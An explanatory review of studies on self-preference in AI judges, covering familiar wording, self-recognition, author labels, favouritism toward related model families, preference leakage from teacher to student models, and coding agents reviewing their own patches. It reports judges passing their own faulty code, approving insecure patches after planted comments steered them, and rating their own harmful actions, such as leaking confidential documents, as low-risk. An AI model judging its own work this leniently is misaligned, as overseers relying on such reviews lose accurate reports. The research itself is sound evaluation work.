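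One of the small judges, the Open Assistant model oasst-pythia-12b, also doesn't fit the explanation well. Its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, and it favored predictable answers more than people did, yet its bias score was slightly negative. This isn't a clear counterexample, because the fairness measure lowers the bias scores of weak models and raises those of strong ones.

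Perplexity is also a fairly weak predictor of what a judge will choose. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judge M-Prometheus-14B compared answers in different languages, and its preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. It also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

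### Familiarity and recognition in code reviews

Pombal and colleagues checked whether familiarity could explain their ratios, which compare a judge's false passes on its own work with those on unrelated models' work. For each of nine open-weight judges, they sorted all twelve models' outputs into four equal groups by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each group. If familiarity fully explained the ratios, they should have been close to 1 in every group.

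In the most familiar group, the combined ratio for the nine judges was 1.48 on code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on formal instructions. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative; in one, the interval for code ran from 0 to 44.

The result on code counts against familiarity as a complete explanation, but the matching is coarse. Most of a judge's own programs fall into the most familiar quarter, and they may still be more familiar than the other programs there. Closer matching could lower the 1.48. The test also requires access to a model's internals, so it leaves out GPT-5, which had by far the highest ratio on code.

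Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine judges whether they had written each output, then calculated separate ratios for the outputs that a judge correctly claimed and those it failed to claim:

| Task | Judge claims its own output | Judge doesn't claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical conversations | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Formal instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, the judges were lenient towards their own programs only when they claimed to have written them. The recognition hypothesis predicts this, but a judge could also both claim and pass a program because it looks good. The pattern could also arise if the judges that claim almost everything are the ones most lenient towards themselves, since the table would then partly compare different judges. Separate results for each judge would address the differences between judges, but not the effect of how good a program looks.

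Length is another possible explanation. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on code rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. But length doesn't have a consistent effect on self-preference. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places on average, yet the models favoured their own single answers less when they were longer than usual, by 0.54 places for each doubling. In the simulated consultations, the models favoured their own longer conversations more, by 0.24 to 0.33 places.

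### Changing two words

A more direct test is to change the wording and see whether the verdict changes. Mahbub and Feng (2026) did this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* with QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words and four-option questions. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and gave a short reason. They then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one option was correct. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, though it deserved 66%.

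Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, avoiding words that appeared in the question. All five judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four further judges:

| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | After the swap | Identifies its own answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
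| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Harmful self-preference fell by 3 to 7 points, so wording has some effect, but most of the wrong votes remained.

To check whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, the researchers hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the swap, and found no difference in quality. They also asked models that had not written the altered answers to judge them. Judges changed their preferences far more when the altered answer was their own.

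Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that the swap works by making the answer harder to recognise. But a judge that merely preferred predictable wording would react the same way. A model's own text consists largely of words to which it assigns high probability, so swapping in a synonym usually reduces the text's predictability more for that model than for others. Some software for detecting machine-written text relies on this effect, which gave Mahbub and Feng the idea for the swap.

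The recognition figures don't clearly support their interpretation either. Across the five main judges, recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63 when the judge's own answer was wrong. But Mistral Small, which almost never identified its own answer, picked its wrong answers most often and improved most after the swap.

The swap also led some judges to reject their own answers when those answers were correct. When Mahbub and Feng included the pairs in which the judge's own answer was correct, DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy fell by 2.8 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 5.4. Changing the wording evidently made DeepSeek-V3 less likely to choose its own answer, whether it was right or wrong.

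The researchers found similar effects on code. An outside model rewrote programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B in a different style, and tests confirmed that the new versions gave the same output. When Llama 3.3 70B's program was wrong and GPT-3.5's was right, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy as a judge rose from 22.7% to 54.5% after the rewrite, although its ability to identify its own program hardly changed (13.6% before and 14.3% after). Against the five other opponents, its recognition fell for three and stayed the same for two. The largest fall, from 33.3% to 20.0%, was against Phi-3.5, the only opponent against which its accuracy didn't improve. The samples are small (only about 22 programs in the GPT-3.5 comparison), so these figures can't show whether a loss of recognition caused the improvement.

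### When both answers have the same style

Mahbub and Feng asked each judge to paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. If style were the main cause of self-preference, this should have reduced it much further. Instead, harmful self-preference rose, and the judges became better at identifying the answer that was originally theirs.

Familiar wording can't explain this result, because the rewrite should have made the competitor's answer more familiar and therefore more attractive to the judge. Mahbub and Feng argue that when the answers don't differ in style, the judge picks the one it agrees with, and may identify that answer as its own for the same reason. They call this "shared belief".

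Hiding an author's style can't remove this kind of preference. A good judge needs some of it, because it has to rely on its own view of which answer is correct. This preference resembles the shared mistakes that Roytburg and colleagues tested for, but those mistakes could not explain excess self-preference in general.

The rise may also occur because a judge that disagrees with an answer weakens the answer's argument when rewriting it, even if the judge is trying to preserve the meaning. The human quality check was for synonym swaps, which change much less.

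To test whether style or belief matters more, the researchers paired the judge's wrong option with the competitor's reasoning, and the competitor's correct option with reasoning written by the judge. The three larger models, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the correct option when their own reasoning supported it, while the two smaller models became less likely.

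Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models can prefer their own writing even when it contradicts their original choice. But the quality of the reasoning could also produce this difference between strong and weak models. Strong models probably write more convincing reasons than most of their competitors, and weak models less convincing ones, so a judge that always chose the more convincing argument would behave in much the same way.

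### Judging choices instead of writing

Chae and colleagues removed the author's wording altogether by having models choose from 200 ready-made sentences that no model had written. Each sentence described an event, character, setting or style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked the 20 sentences they considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 sets for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether they made a story worth telling. The sentences appeared in a random order.

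The sets still contained clues about which model had chosen them. A simple program that compared each set with the most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, versus 10% for guessing. Some models were much more consistent in their choices than others. On average, two of GPT-5.5's sets shared about 12 sentences and two of Claude Opus 4.7's shared about 7, while two of Mistral Large 3's shared fewer than 3. Two random sets would share 2 on average.

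When the authors were hidden, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to +0.06 points on the seven-point scale. This estimate adjusts for quality and strictness and leaves out the two undiscriminating judges.

Chae and colleagues argue that this counts against the familiarity hypothesis, because each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar. But the hypothesis is mainly about wording, and the perplexity of a shuffled list of ready-made sentences probably depends very little on which judge picked them. The experiment therefore removes the differences in familiarity needed to test the hypothesis. The result does show that a model need not favour its own choices when they contain none of its writing.

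The sentence-selection task is weaker evidence against shared belief. A model that picks the 20 most useful sentences might be expected to judge its selection favorably later, but most of these models chose quite different sentences each time. They had no stable judgment that a later evaluation could match, unlike a model that repeatedly gives the same answer to a reading question.

### "Your own selection"

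In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had chosen each set, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs, matching one of the judge's own sets with another model's set that the judge had rated almost equally. The judge then rated every set again under two prompts, with three repetitions of each. One prompt described the set as "your own selection", and the other attributed it to "another language model".

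The average scores followed the label and not the true author:

| Who chose the set | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points. It had the strongest effect on how interdependent the story elements seemed (0.57) and on originality (0.53), and the weakest on coherence (0.29). Since the sets were identical, neither wording nor quality can explain the difference.

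All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other model" label, but their scores changed from their earlier unlabeled ratings in different ways. Six raised the scores of sets described as their own and lowered those of sets described as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores by 0.28 points under the "own" label and barely changed them under the other. GPT-5.5 lowered scores by 0.34 points under the "other model" label and left them almost unchanged under the "own" label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, which may be a reaction to the added sentence itself.

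A judge can also behave quite differently with labels than without them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own sets well below other models' in the first experiment, but had the largest label effect of the ten, at 0.65 points.

The effect looks like favouritism, but a judge might also treat the label as information about quality. If it assumes that it is more capable than a typical language model, it may expect an unnamed model's selection to be worse. A label such as "a leading language model" would help to separate the two explanations. Chae and colleagues avoided real names because, in a 2025 experiment by Saraf and others, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge.

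The label effect also appeared with ordinary text, though it was smaller. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a common style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12, so the judges didn't simply favor anything described as theirs.

### Naming the real authors

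Showing real names had almost the opposite effect in the medical study. Ansari and colleagues had the judges rerank the eight answers to each of 200 questions from the study with each author's name shown. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, and the drop was statistically reliable across the judges as a group. Claude Opus 5 was the only individual judge with a clear change, from 0.98 to 0.88.

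Several differences between the experiments could explain their conflicting results. The label "Your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author, while a model name does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own, and Bai and colleagues found that models often don't. The medical judges also had eight full answers to compare, so they needed a label less than judges rating a single list of story elements.

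The study's measure of bias may also matter, because it uses the other judges' rankings as the standard. If a respected name led the other judges to rank an answer higher, the author's measured bias would fall even if its own ranking stayed the same.

Labels can change verdicts, as when GPT-4 reversed its verdicts on the 2024 news summaries after the names were swapped. But the medical judges showed nearly all of their bias before they saw any names. Labels can't have caused that part, so the bias needs another explanation wherever the author is hidden.

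### Which explanation fits best?

Familiar wording is the simplest explanation for bias without labels, because the judge doesn't need to know who wrote the answer. It accounts for the small judges' preference for predictable answers by any model, and it can explain why replacing two words with synonyms or changing the coding style weakens a judge's preference for its own work. But it predicts self-preference in more judges than show it. All five models that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested were more certain when reading their own answers than when reading other models'. If that is true of most models, and judges generally prefer predictable text, nearly every judge should favour its own answers. Yet nine of the 20 judges in Yang and colleagues' study favoured other models' answers. Judges must differ in how strongly they prefer familiar text, or other preferences must sometimes outweigh that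 one.

Shared belief is the best explanation for the rise in self-preference after the judges had rewritten their competitors' answers. It applies most naturally to questions with a definite answer, where a model can repeat its own mistake when judging. It may also apply to open-ended tasks if a model consistently favours certain content. For example, Ansari and colleagues suggest that medical judges may favour answers that use the kinds of evidence they prefer.

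Self-recognition could explain the split in the code reviews, but little of this evidence requires that explanation. Mistral Small favoured its own wrong answers even though it almost never identified its own work. Llama 3.3 70B judged restyled code better, but the improvement didn't follow the changes in how well it recognised its own programs.

The label experiments do make one part of the recognition hypothesis more plausible. A judge changes its scores when told that it wrote an answer, so it might do the same if it recognized its own writing without a label. Researchers could test this by giving a judge pairs of answers with the same content and equal perplexity, one of which it wrote, and checking whether it still prefers its own.

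## Does a judge also favour models related to it?

If self-preference comes from familiar wording or shared beliefs, a judge should also favour other models that write and reason as it does, most likely those closely related to it. Most studies find some favouritism of this kind, but its size varies greatly with the judge and the task. Switching judges may therefore not avoid the bias if the new judge is closely related to the model that wrote the answers.

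### Kinds of relatedness

Two models can be related in several ways, and sometimes in more than one at once:

- *The same model* writes and judges, as in ordinary self-preference.
- *The same series* includes both models, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They have similar designs and much of the same training data.
- *The same developer* made both models, but in different series, as with GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.
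- *One model learned from the other's output.* The developers can be different. Vicuna, for example, is Meta's LLaMA with further training on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use similar categories. They call the last kind "inheritance" and extend it to models made by training an existing model further.

### Holding the answers fixed

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how much judges favoured related models in four families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. A model from each family answered the same 194 everyday requests. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers to each request in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts. If a judge's choice changed with the order, each answer received half a vote.

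The obvious way to look for bias is to check whether a judge votes for its own family more than for others. This is misleading when some families write better answers. Suppose a Qwen judge and a Yi judge both compare the two families' answers to the same 100 requests:

| Judge | Votes for Qwen's answers | Votes for Yi's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 66 | 34 |
| Yi | 54 | 46 |

Both judges prefer Qwen's answers overall. The Qwen judge gives Qwen models 32 more votes than Yi models, and the Yi judge gives Qwen models 8 more. Qwen's answers may simply be better, so these gaps alone don't show that the Qwen judge is heavily biased towards its own family or that the Yi judge is slightly biased against its own.

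The solution is to compare the judges on the same answers, reading down the columns instead of across the rows, as in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues. The Qwen and Yi judges each give their own family's answers 12 more votes than the other judge does.

With only two families, these two differences can't show which judge is biased. They are always equal, because every vote for one family is a vote against the other. A larger panel helps. If only one of four judges were biased, and it took votes equally from the other three families, its bias would raise each of their differences by a ninth as much as its own family's.

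Awuni and colleagues express the correction as follows. Let *P*(*j*,*c*) be the average share of the vote that judge *j* gives to family *c*. It equals one half, plus the general strength of that family's answers, *b*, plus any extra support from this particular judge, γ:

$$P(j,c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

The naive measure compares a judge's support for its own family *f* with its support for the other three, and works out at 4/3 × (*b* + γ). A strong family therefore looks biased even if γ is zero. The corrected measure, or lift, compares the four judges' support for family *f*:

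$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

The strength of the answers cancels out. These are the results, with both measures in percentage points:

| Family | Share from its own judge | Share from the other judges | Naive measure | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
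| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The naive measure has a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers. It makes Qwen look by far the most biased and Yi look fair, although the two have the same lift. All four lifts are significantly above zero and average 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

One of the paper's robustness checks has the same problem. When Awuni and colleagues left out the Qwen judge, the average fell to 3.7 points, which they take as a sign that the families contribute unequally. But Qwen's strong answers stayed in the comparison without a judge from their own family, which made the other three judges look less biased. The corrected lifts of those three families average 6.5 points, so the Qwen judge did not cause most of the effect.

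### How firm is the result?

The judges' extra votes for their own families may be correct, since they may detect merits that the other judges miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues added the verdicts of two human raters to a statistical model of 248 of the comparisons. The effect of belonging to the same family barely changed (from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds), so the quality differences that the raters agreed on don't explain it. But the raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they saw, and subtler differences in quality could still play a part.

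The judges also reversed 55% of their choices when the order of the answers changed, and the Gemma judge reversed 79%. Each answer in a reversed pair gets half a vote, which cancels out any preference for a family, so the true lift may be larger. The average lift was 21.1 points on the pairs where judges were consistent, but those pairs come disproportionately from the steadier judges, so they are not a fair sample.

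The line between favouring related models and favouring one's own work is also less clear than Awuni and colleagues suggest. They state that no judge rated its own answers. But they repeated the judging of the same answers with a smaller model from each family, so in one of the two runs at least some judges had probably written the answers they were judging. The lift was almost the same in both runs, at 6.7 points with the larger judges and 6.6 with the smaller ones. If one of these figures does include self-preference, a judge favours the work of another model in its family about as much as its own.

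An advantage of this size could affect a leaderboard. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, which ranks models by a judge's votes, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than 6.7 points. The advantage and the gaps are different quantities, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

### Relatives' text is easier to predict

Awuni and colleagues also measured the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average natural-log probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4. On average, judges therefore assigned about twice as much probability to each token in answers from their own family.

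This fits the idea that judges reward familiar wording. Before the researchers accounted for predictability, an answer's odds of winning a judge's vote were about 35% higher if the judge and the model that wrote the answer came from the same family. Afterwards, the odds were about 12% higher, still a statistically significant difference. The underlying coefficient fell by 61%.

That doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because two models that learned from the same data may find each other's sentences predictable and also agree on what a good answer should contain. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality, much as Mahbub and Feng used synonyms to test self-preference.

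### Separating relatives from the judge itself

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated the two kinds of favour together. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 requests and then scored all 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people scored every answer on the same criteria. In simplified form, the researchers' equation is

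$$\text{score} = \text{judge} + \beta_j \cdot \text{human score} + \gamma_j \cdot \text{self} + \lambda_F \cdot \text{relative} + \text{criterion}$$

The "judge" term accounts for how strict each judge is, and β shows how closely a judge follows the human scores. "Self" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "relative" is 1 if another model in its family did. γ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers, and λ is the bonus that judges in a family give their relatives' answers.

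GPT and Claude judges favoured their relatives, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra credit to both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Those two older models also favoured their relatives but showed almost no self-preference. The effects were small. The self-preference of the more biased judges was around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most scores were between 0.90 and 1, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also only about 0.02.

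The equation has no term for the author model, so it can have a problem similar to the vote table's. If all language models rate GPT's style more highly than people do, GPT judges will seem to favour their own family even if Claude judges rate that style just as highly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the human scores with scores from judges in a model family they had excluded from the analysis. A preference shared by all language models would then affect the reference scores too. GPT and Claude judges still favoured related models.

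### False passes for relatives' work

Pombal and colleagues also calculated their ratio for model families, replacing the judge's false-pass rate on its own work with its rate on related models' work. A ratio of 1 again means equal treatment.

| Judge | Relatives | Own code | Relatives' code | Relatives' medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | 20.2 | 11.9 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.10 |
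| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Qwen 3 30B and 4B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B and 4B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.02 |

On code, most judges were more lenient with related models than with unrelated ones, and this difference was much larger for the two OpenAI models. On medical answers, the Claude and Llama judges were stricter with related models. A family's ratio on one task is therefore a poor guide to how its judges will behave on another.

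The large OpenAI ratios may partly reflect how hard the errors were to spot. GPT-OSS-120B marked as passed about 30% of the tests that GPT-5's programs had failed, but only 20% of those its own programs had failed, which makes sense if a stronger programmer makes subtler mistakes. The control for difficulty described earlier supports this reading. On tests that both models had failed, GPT-5 favoured its own program over GPT-OSS-120B's at least as strongly as over Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so there is no sign that it was more lenient towards GPT-OSS-120B than towards Claude.

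Comparing judges on the same answers also weakens another of the paper's findings. Pombal and colleagues report that Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models on the medical test, especially the small Gemma 3 4B. Relative to each judge's usual strictness, the two larger Gemma models gave it 3.1 and 4.4 points too many on a 100-point scale, but two Llama judges and two Qwen judges also gave it between 3.2 and 4.9 too many. Its answers seem to have appealed to both related and unrelated judges.

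### Evidence for a smaller effect

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models that had learned different characters, meaning different dispositions and values, rate the same stories. A judge's character changed the scores it gave, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Sharing a model family with the author did not help a judge recognise the author's character.

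A judge's character can therefore change its scores without making it favour particular models' work. The child-safety test CAREBench also found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards models from their own families.

A slight preference fits the other studies, which often found an effect of a few points or less. Stories are only one kind of work, and the evidence from code and medical answers shows that the effect depends heavily on the task. Overall, the evidence supports a modest average effect, with some judges showing none and a few showing much more on particular tasks.

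### Students trained on a judge's answers

Li and colleagues studied models related through training data. Developers often use a strong model, the teacher, to write example answers for training a weaker one, the student, and then use the teacher as the judge. Li and colleagues call the student's resulting advantage *preference leakage*, because the student picks up the teacher's preferences from the data.

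The researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 requests. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They chose versions of these two models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, since that training might have included other models' answers. The resulting student models then answered the questions in two tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and their teachers judged which student had done better.

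In one AlpacaEval comparison, GPT-4o preferred its own student 55.1% of the time, but Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student only 36.8% of the time. The average of the two is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini's student won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average for that student. The preference leakage score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4%. In general, if *w*ᵢⱼ is the win rate of teacher *i*'s student when teacher *j* judges, and *a*ᵢ is that student's average under the two teachers, then

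$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{11}-a_1}{a_1} + \frac{w_{22}-a_2}{a_2}\right)$$

When the two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates, which was 18.3 percentage points here.

Averaged over both tests, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). GPT-4o and Llama could still have judged unfairly, because the score measures only differences between the two judges. If both favoured the same style, each would favour the other's student as much as its own.

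To see how leakage depends on relatedness, Li and colleagues kept to Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, and varied the link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

| Link between judge and data writer | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inherited, same requests | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inherited, different requests | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
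| Same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Even in the first row, the judge is rating a student that learned from its answers, not the answers themselves. In the inherited cases, the student is a second Mistral model, trained on data written by a first Mistral model that had learned from the judge's answers. The second model had never seen the judge's own text, but it kept most of the advantage.

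The exact order of the top three rows means little, because rewording the judges' instructions alone moved the Arena-Hard score for the same model from 28.7% to 38.7%. The drop to 8.9% for the same series is larger and appears in both tests. For the same series, the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the data still came from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For different series, the judges were the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Weaker judges are more likely to guess, which pulls their verdicts towards an even split and lowers the score, so the 2.8% may not be due only to the distance between the models.

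Leakage also depends on how the student learns. It was 5.2% when the student learned from the teachers' choices between existing answers rather than from answers the teachers wrote. Leakage rose steadily with the teacher's share of the answers in mixed training data, and there was no clear safe level.

The judges apparently didn't need to recognise their students to favour them. Asked which of two answers came from its own student, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%. Li and colleagues describe these results as close to guessing, but 30% is well below chance, so Llama could probably tell the students apart but picked the wrong one as its own. The bias more likely comes from the style of the answers. In a later run, with Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping their meaning. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini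 fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### Why a different brand may still be a relative

The students in these experiments were Mistral and Qwen models, and their teachers came from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Someone choosing a judge by brand would have considered GPT-4o independent of a Mistral student, even though the student was trained on GPT-4o's outputs.

This also happens outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues found that three well-known tests with GPT-4 as the judge included models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Three models are too few to attribute the difference to leakage, especially as the two rankings use different questions, but the difference is in the direction leakage would produce.

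Most developers don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to trace such links. Text written by older models is also common on the web, so a new model can learn from another's output without its developer intending it. A model's statements about its own origin aren't reliable evidence of these links either. GLM-4.5 has repeatedly called itself Claude, for example, but this could come from Claude's output in its training data or from other text about Claude.

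Hidden links between models also distort measurements of this bias. If some of the supposedly unrelated models in a comparison have learned from the judge or its relatives, the judge will favour them too, and its bias towards its acknowledged family will look smaller than it is.

The text can reveal some of these links. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on the students' answers, and 82% of the time it identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each model's answers are to the judge. A model whose answers are unusually predictable may be related to the judge, even if its name doesn't suggest it, but it may also just write in a plain, common style.

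## What happens when a model reviews work it has just produced?

Users or automatic messages often ask a coding agent whether a change it wrote earlier in the same conversation is correct. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an automatic message tells an agent that has just submitted a patch to become a "hostile, meticulous reviewer" of its own work and to assume the patch is wrong until it proves otherwise. Here the judge and the author are the same model, and the judge doesn't need a label or familiar style to recognize the patch as its own, because the patch appears in the conversation as its earlier reply.

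### One patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested whether this position makes a model a worse reviewer. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated the same work in three formats:

- *Fresh context:* in a new conversation, the user's message contains the patch and asks for a rating.
- *Same turn:* the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- *Earlier turn:* the patch appears as the assistant's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

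The researchers tested judgements of correctness with SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects. Each report comes with tests that show whether a patch works. They chose bugs that an older Llama model had failed to fix, so that plausible but faulty patches would be common. The models then rated each patch on a ten-point scale.

To test how models judge security, the researchers planted comments in the code that steered models towards insecure solutions. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed these comments, then asked models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. In other scenarios, a model handled email or operated a computer, and some of its actions were harmful, such as sending confidential documents to an outsider.

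### How much worse the reviews become

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with a statistic called AUROC. Suppose someone picks one patch that passes its tests and one that fails, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the judge rated the passing patch higher, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for patches written by GPT-5:

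| Where the patch appears | GPT-5 judges | Claude Sonnet 4 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | not given |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Earlier turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |

GPT-5's ratings of its own patches would put about 1 in 100 pairs of a working and a faulty patch in the wrong order when it gave the ratings in a fresh context, and 11 in 100 when it gave each rating in the same reply as the patch. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since a patch that already scores 9 out of 10 can gain only one point.

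The table covers only one author model, and 0.99 is remarkably high for a judge that doesn't run the code. A reader commenting online on Khullar and colleagues' own summary pointed out that almost all the other judges seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. That would be odd if judges could separate good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, so the exact figures may not hold for other code.

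In one security setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. This may have a second cause, because a model that reviews its patch in the same turn still has the planted comment in its context. Whatever led it to write insecure code could also lead it to approve that code. This can't explain the results on correctness, which involved no planted comments.

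The largest changes occurred in the email scenario. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a real disclosure of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier abstract, reports a more typical change. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

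In the computer scenarios, some models refused to accept that they had taken the harmful action, or substituted a safer one. Khullar and colleagues left these cases out of the comparison, which is understandable because they had no matching pair of ratings. But the exclusion removes the models' strongest objections to their supposed behaviour and may make the models look more lenient than they were.

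Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before it rated the security of code did not consistently change the bias.

### Why the effect is strongest for a model's own work

The three formats differ in wording as well as position. For example, the code is "a proposed code patch" in the fresh-context prompt but "your patch" in the same-turn prompt. To check whether the wording made judges more lenient, Khullar and colleagues used the same formats but put other models' patches where the judge's own reply would normally be. If it did, these patches should have benefited too. For most pairs of models, they gained little or nothing, while judges' own patches gained clearly.

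This result also answers a reader's question in the online discussion about how much of the bias comes from the steps that lead up to a patch. In the earlier-turn format, the researchers can insert a finished patch without those steps, and the judge's own patch still gains more than another model's, so something in the patch itself must matter. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own answers "in some way". This fits the evidence from Asvin G. and Lindsey that models can often tell when someone else has inserted text into their replies.

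Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient when their own patch was also in their own turn. In fresh-context ratings of correctness, the models showed little sign of favouring their own patches over other models', so their general opinion of their code isn't enough to explain the leniency. Models can still be lenient towards their own work in a fresh context. Pombal and colleagues found GPT-5 far more lenient towards its own failed programs when it judged them in separate calls with no author named.

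The pattern is also less consistent outside code. Models judged some harmful computer actions less risky when the actions appeared in their own turn, even though they had not chosen them. With fixed essays on ethical questions, the average change ranged from 0.74 points in the model's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B, and seven of the ten models became harsher. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that lenient shifts were more common than harsh ones in this test, but both could be true if the harsh shifts were fewer but larger.

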